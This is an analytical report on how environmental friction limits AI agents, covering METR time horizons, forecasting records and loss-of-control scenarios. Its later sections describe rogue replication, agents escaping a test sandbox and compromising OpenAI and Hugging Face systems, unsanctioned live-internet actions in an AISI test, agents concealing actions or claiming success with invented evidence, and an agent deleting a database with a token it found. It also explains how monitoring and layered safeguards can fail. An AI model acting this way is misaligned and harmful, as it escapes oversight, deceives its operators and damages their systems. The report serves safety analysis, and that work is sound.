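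All of this assumes that the two rates stay fixed, that each step is independent of the others and that no fatal failure can be undone. Real agents recover from many obstacles, so the rate of fatal friction depends partly on the agent. An agent that meets a blocker at 5% of steps and gets around four out of five has a fatal rate of 1%, as in the table. If a better model gets around nine out of ten, the fatal rate halves and the cap rises from 69 steps to about 138, even though the environment is unchanged. The cap therefore holds only for friction that no agent can get around, such as a permission that only a manager can grant.

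The assumption of a fixed failure rate is also doubtful. In Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, decisive errors tended to come early. If the risk is concentrated near the start, doubling a task's length adds less risk than the formula implies. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks also suggest this. At a constant risk per hour, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would mean about 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 35%.

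Some friction doesn't build up with each step. For example, an agent either has access to a customer database or it doesn't, so a longer task in the same database adds no further risk of refusal. In the model, 1% friction per step blocks 18% of 20-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks. If 18% of tasks instead lacked a necessary permission regardless of length, even a perfect reasoner could complete at most 82% of tasks, but that ceiling would not fall as tasks got longer. Forecasts for long tasks depend heavily on which case is closer to the truth, and counting failures by cause doesn't settle that.

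### Time horizons and the friction they leave out

Many forecasts of what agents will be able to do rely on time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works.

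METR removes much of the friction before it measures a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes self-contained, clearly specified tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR first tries each model on a small set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes "spurious failures". During the main test, METR restarts the runs if the infrastructure breaks. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it puts the time horizon close to the frictionless rows of the table.

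Kwa and colleagues recognised that their tasks were tidier than most work. They scored tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, such as whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time or can use up a limited resource. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict. However, they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that they could also be improving at a similar rate on ordinary work, even if they perform worse on it. No task scored above 8 out of 16, so it's unclear whether this holds for the messiest work.

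Messiness also differs from friction, because an unfamiliar situation can defeat an agent whose tools all work. In a later METR study, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, because some of the work that passed the tests still wasn't good enough. Friction can't explain that drop, since only the grading changed.

METR's data also conflict with the idea that every step carries an independent risk. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, only about 3% of them would give the same result all six times. Much of the failure is therefore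 concentrated in particular tasks, and a company that learned which tasks its agent can handle could get a success rate well above 50% by giving it only those.

### The 2026 figures and their critics

Time horizons grew so fast in 2026 that METR's tasks became too short to measure them. In mid-January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected horizons to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because it had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

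Human completion times are also poorly measured for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Forecasters can therefore trust the speed of the trend more than any model's estimated horizon, unless the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

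Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, capability isn't necessarily improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, so this effect can't explain the growth since GPT-5. Difficulty could also level off among tasks that take weeks, where METR has little data.

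In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither exercise depends much on outside systems, so these weaknesses look like poor judgment, which repairing tools would probably not fix.

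### The gap between benchmarks and company work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. Naam compared the chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of agents. The comparison used the 80% horizon, which is the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For matched models, the horizon based on METR's chart was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, Naam puts the chart-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than one would expect from the chart.

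The step-by-step model would produce this pattern if friction were the cause, because better reasoning raises scores on a frictionless benchmark much faster than it improves results at work. But friction that occurs at a constant rate can't explain so large a gap. In the model, removing friction multiplies the manageable length by 1 / (1 − *s*), where *s* is friction's share of the risk. The highest share in the studies of failed runs is 41%, from the broad count for customer service, which gives a factor of 1.7. For a factor of 33, friction would have to make up 97% of the risk.

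Friction that blocks whole tasks could more easily produce a gap as large as the one Naam reports for OpenAI. Naam considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for any agent, perhaps because nobody has granted the necessary access. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the others. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, the task length at which it can do that falls by almost three quarters. If 19.5% of tasks are impossible, that length falls about 36-fold, slightly more than the gap for OpenAI. At 20%, the agent would have to complete every remaining task, so no task length qualifies. A modest share of blocked tasks can therefore make the 80% horizon in a real workplace very short, even when agents handle long tasks well.

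There are other explanations that have nothing to do with friction:

- Naam's chart-based horizons are estimates. They convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's hours.
- METR's hours are those of a capable newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the project. Somebody who already knows the project would often need less time, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.
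- A researcher at OpenAI wants a result that is useful, while METR's main tests ask only whether it passes an automatic check.
- Twelve minutes falls inside the stretch where, on METR's tasks, human time says little about difficulty. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, a 12-minute horizon may represent almost the same ability as a 30-minute one.

Naam is right that the chart doesn't predict how long a task people can hand to an agent at work. METR largely agrees, and writes that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. But the two forecasts differ on how much of the gap between the chart and performance at work would close if OpenAI or Google repaired their tools, and the data can't show that.

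### Whether reliability is keeping up

An agent that succeeds half the time can be useful if somebody checks its work, but many companies would need 99% reliability before they let it work unsupervised. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, a model's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about 1/69 as long. A model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

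On METR's tasks, reliability does seem to be improving in step with average success. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical comparison supports this indirectly. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR's original method gives each model its own β. If all models share one β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two must grow at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared-β version predicted held-out results better than the original on 11 of 12 measures. A simpler curve can predict better just because the data are noisy, so small differences in β between models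 may still exist. But if the 80% horizon had grown much more slowly than the 50% horizon, the shared-β version should have done worse.

Nobody has shown the same for a 99% success rate. METR says measuring that would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is faulty, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. At that level, faults in the benchmark affect the score as much as the agent's mistakes do.

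Company data are less encouraging. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, yet Naam's estimate for the 80% horizon is still only minutes. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, an agent that succeeded on 80% of 12-minute tasks would succeed on 50% of 37-minute tasks, but OpenAI's agents still succeeded on close to 50% of tasks that took several hours. Many short tasks must therefore be failing for reasons that have little to do with length. Missing access or a misunderstood request could be the cause, and a model that can work coherently for longer wouldn't help much with either.

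### What the forecasting record adds

If friction held agents back, forecasters would likely have overestimated revenue and everyday use more than benchmark scores. Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some by superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. Almost everyone had expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though just slightly.

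| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
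| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Benchmark forecasts were the furthest off. Todd had expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but they did so more than three years earlier. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early, and use at work was 1.4 times what most had expected. Friction may have kept revenue and use lower than they would have been with working tools, but both still exceeded predictions.

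A forecast error measures how far results differed from expectations, though, and people who forecast revenue may already have allowed for slow company systems. Revenue is also a poor measure of whether agents succeed, because customers often pay for the computing an agent uses. An agent that spends an afternoon retrying a broken login can earn its developer money. Of Todd's forecasts, only the one for revenue may turn out too high. Its median is $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026.

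Mathematics surprised forecasters more than anything else. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. A proof doesn't require customer records or a manager's approval, so mathematics is close to a test of reasoning without friction from the environment. Proofs are also easy to check automatically, which lets developers train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Both features favour fast progress, and we can't tell from the forecasting record how much each contributed.

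Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Todd's errors also shrank after the end of 2025, once it was clear that the faster trend of recent years would continue.

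Some forecasts were instead too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that its quantitative measures were advancing at 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Naam, however, calculates that its 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. A forecast can apparently be close on benchmarks and revenue and still be far too optimistic about how much work people can hand over to AI.

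That fits a wider pattern. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI well mostly did so by extending technical trends, and that their record on politics, economics and culture is worse. Problems with a company's permissions and data are more like the latter subjects, because they depend on budgets, law and office politics, and nobody has charted how fast companies fix them. The small effect on GDP and employment matches the slow-adoption forecast, but nearly everyone else predicted it too, so it gives little reason to prefer that forecast.

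## What the mix of failures means for loss-of-control scenarios

In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. The obstacles that slow an agent's useful work, such as an expired login, would also hinder an agent acting this way. If published scenarios assume that everything the agent tries will work, these obstacles are a reason to think those scenarios less likely.

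### What an agent would have to do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, lists three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where the systems have the access and opportunity to do harm. The third condition concerns the environment, so friction is relevant to loss of control.

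In most loss-of-control scenarios, the agent has to obtain money and computing power, keep running when people try to shut it down, and carry out plans over long periods. METR calls this "rogue replication", meaning that AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that an agent would need to manage tasks that take a person weeks.

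Other scenarios require agents to overcome fewer obstacles. An agent inside an AI laboratory might do serious harm with the computers it already uses. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them. This doesn't require agents to overcome any obstacles, so obstacles would slow it only by making agents less useful.

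### Obstacles in the scenarios and the tests

Some published scenarios run without setbacks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes an agent in a laboratory that spends several weeks gathering computing power and copying itself elsewhere. No request is refused, no server crashes and no copy fails to start. But the scenario is meant to show investigators what to look for, and an agent that got stuck in the first week would not serve that purpose.

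According to the *International AI Safety Report*, current agents consistently fail on longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also can't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes adapting to obstacles without help in its definition of autonomous replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats the environment, including access controls and limits on infrastructure, as a separate factor that can enable or constrain an agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) acknowledges that an agent acting on its own initiative would face more barriers than one that people had deployed to spread.

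These authors therefore mostly do consider friction, but a list of obstacles doesn't show how much they reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* itself counts the lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence. Its list is also becoming dated, because the time horizons METR measures have grown a great deal since the report came out in February 2026.

Tests of these abilities leave out many real-world obstacles. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of tasks that self-replication would require, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new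 machines and keep their access. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

Evaluators have good reason to keep such tests tidy, because a broken tool could hide a dangerous ability. When AISI improved the harness of one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. An evaluator using only the older harness would have underestimated the model.

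*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. None gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real deployment. The researchers rate loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. They rate autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two available studies point in opposite directions.

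Uuk and colleagues warn that artificial tests may understate the real risk. For replication, tests could easily overstate it instead, since AISI's tasks are easier than the real ones. The review by Uuk and colleagues also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. METR's judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step up from its predecessor likewise concerns a 2025 model, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. These findings are of limited use for judging late-2026 models.

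### How friction lowers the risk

The longer a plan is, the more likely friction is to end it. In the step-by-step model from the discussion of forecasts, an agent with a 0.2% chance of a fatal reasoning error at each step completes 67% of 200-step plans if nothing in its environment fails. If each step also has a 1% chance of fatal friction, the agent completes only 9%.

A similar calculation is possible with AISI's results, which cover four stages: getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each stage would complete all four 13% of the time. The actual rate for the 2025 models was presumably much lower, because the later stages and the real versions of the tasks are harder.

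An agent acting alone would also have nobody to repair its environment. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents could continue after crashes only because the researchers had changed the harness to restart them. A runaway agent would need to arrange its own restarts. It would also depend on outside services, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests a single piece of wrong data often made a run fail.

Unnoticed mistakes would make matters worse for the agent. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, visible signs of trouble typically appeared well after the decisive error, and agents often claimed success with invented evidence. A runaway agent that wrongly believed it had a working copy elsewhere might take a risk it could not recover from.

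However, most of these failures come from the agents' reasoning, and better models make fewer reasoning mistakes. The protection therefore weakens as models improve, without anyone deciding to remove it. If the "weeks" in *The AI Risk Spectrum* means 80 hours of work, GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes was too short by a factor of 35. A horizon of 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure reliably in May 2026, is too short by a factor of only five.

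If the risk of failure is constant per hour, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete an 80-hour plan about 3% of the time. This figure is rough, because the risk probably isn't constant and METR's tasks contain little friction. But even a 3% chance could be enough if the agent can try many times.

### Two hundred attempts

If an attempt has a 2% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success:

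1 − (1 − 0.02)^200 ≈ 0.98

Two hundred attempts is plausible, since companies can run many copies of the same model at once. The weaker assumption is that the attempts are independent. If they all meet the same identity check and the model can't pass it, they will all fail. In the table below, the average chance of success per attempt is always 2%, but the attempts increasingly depend on one shared barrier.

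| Chance that the shared barrier is passable at all | Chance per attempt if it is | Chance of at least one success in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent attempts) | 2% | 98% |
| 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

Real attempts would probably fall between the first row and the last. Copies of one model share its weaknesses. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time, so further attempts at those tasks would achieve little. But 200 companies with different systems don't all have the same barrier, so an agent that runs in all of them has better odds than one that tries the same cloud provider 200 times.

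Failed attempts can also expose an agent, so its chance of eventually succeeding depends heavily on whether anybody is monitoring it. If each failure has a 5% chance of leading somebody to shut down every copy, the chance that one attempt succeeds before the shutdown is only 29%, instead of 98%, even when the attempts are independent.

In a July 2026 test at AISI, agents made 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across those attempts. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents took such action in 10 of the 122 runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 runs would be 92%.

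None of the 19 actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but its maintainer rejected the code. Still, 19 failures are too few to show that success is very unlikely. If each action had an independent 15% chance of success, all 19 would still fail about 5% of the time.

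The 10 runs in 122 are not a rate for ordinary use either. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do, and acknowledges that AISI's design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on July 28. In the calculation above, an agent might therefore have several days to make further attempts.

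### Inside AI laboratories

Laboratories build their internal systems so that agents can work in them easily. An agent there may already have computing power, code and research tools, so it doesn't need to earn money or pass a cloud provider's identity check. Many of the obstacles the *International AI Safety Report* lists therefore don't apply. The report notes that an agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to replicate that a customer service chatbot lacks.

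AI laboratories are also the first to run the most capable models, sometimes long before release. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents in laboratories repair infrastructure as part of their work. A study of failed customer-service runs, in which agents often lacked information, provides very little evidence about how much the environment would hinder such an agent.

This is a good argument against relying on friction for safety, but it doesn't mean that agents could easily escape control inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents still failed most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them. A laboratory also has engineers who know its systems and can switch them off. The remaining protection comes from the agents' mistakes, the staff's attention and the safeguards the laboratory has chosen to build. As models improve, the laboratory will have to depend more on its staff and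 safeguards.

### Repairs that help every agent

Companies have a reason to remove accidental friction, because a broken connection costs them money every day. The engineer who repairs it is unlikely to ask whether the fault was also preventing something harmful. The repaired connection will work just as well for an agent acting against the company's wishes.

The effect on long plans could be large. In the 200-step example, cutting the chance of fatal friction from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the agent's success rate from 9% to 55%, even though its reasoning is no better. A company that wanted its agents to complete long projects would welcome that result.

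The repairs will take time, since many companies still spend years sorting out their data and permissions. If these problems persist in most companies, they limit the economic effect of agents. They give less protection against a runaway agent, which needs only a few places where somebody has fixed them.

Some obstacles will remain after the repairs because the owner wants them there. A cloud provider that checks its customers' identities to prevent fraud won't drop the check just because it hinders agents. But the *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may face pressure to invest less in limits on access and permissions when these are expensive or slow to develop. OpenAI's costly restrictions on its training environments show that companies don't always give in to that pressure.

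### Agents that go around barriers

In all these calculations, friction ends an attempt, but a persistent agent may try to get around it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment while pursuing their task and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, examined the case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Its more serious concern is that training can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do.

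The incident is strong evidence that a barrier doesn't necessarily stop a capable agent. It is weaker evidence about how agents behave elsewhere, because it happened in a cybersecurity test, which rewards agents for getting past barriers. The law firm Lowenstein points out that this incident and similar ones at Anthropic and AISI all occurred outside ordinary commercial use and involved reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

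Many agents are much less persistent. When researchers disabled a tool but left another route open, older models often didn't find it. But a single unusually persistent model could cause the harm, so average persistence is a poor guide. According to Civil Service World, the model Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

Obstacles in the environment can also lead an agent to take harmful actions. If the PocketOS agent's credentials had worked, it would have had no reason to look for the token it used to delete the database. Developers want agents that recover from faults, but an agent that has learned to keep trying after a time-out may also keep trying after it is refused permission. One way to teach the difference is to train agents on tasks they have no permitted way to complete, like those of Chen and colleagues.

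### Accidental friction and designed safeguards

Suppose two agents try to buy computing power and fail. A bug in the payment page stops one, and a rule that a person must approve any purchase over $100 stops the other. A count of failed runs would probably classify both as friction, but only the rule is a safeguard. A developer may fix the bug next week without telling anyone, while the rule has an owner who can test it with trial purchases and be alerted whenever an agent reaches the limit.

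The published shares of friction combine deliberate barriers with faults in tools. More than half of the failures in Barke and colleagues' narrow count involved blocked access, such as logins and paywalls. Most of those barriers were deliberate, although they were usually meant to stop scrapers or non-subscribers, not a runaway agent. A high share of friction therefore doesn't show how much protection would remain after companies repaired their tools.

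Designed safeguards don't work automatically either. AISI's experts have broken the safeguards against misuse in every system they have tested. They needed 10 minutes to get answers to forbidden biological questions from one system, and more than seven hours from another released six months later. AISI found that how well a model resisted attack depended most on the developer's effort and had almost no connection with the model's general capability. These tests involved people trying to misuse a model, so they are only indirect evidence about containing an agent. But they show that deliberate work can strengthen a safeguard, whereas nobody works to make a buggy payment page better at stopping agents.

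The *International AI Safety Report* recommends several independent layers of defence, so that one can hold if another fails. If each of three layers misses one harmful action in ten, and they fail independently, only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same stolen password gets past all three, or they all rely on the same monitoring model, the figure could be close to one in ten. Accidental friction makes a poor extra layer because nobody knows how often it would stop a harmful action or how long it will last.

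The UN panel also doubts that safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Regular testing against the newest models would at least show when a safeguard had stopped working. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writes that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities. Automatic alerts when an agent reaches a spending limit could help with detection if somebody reads them.
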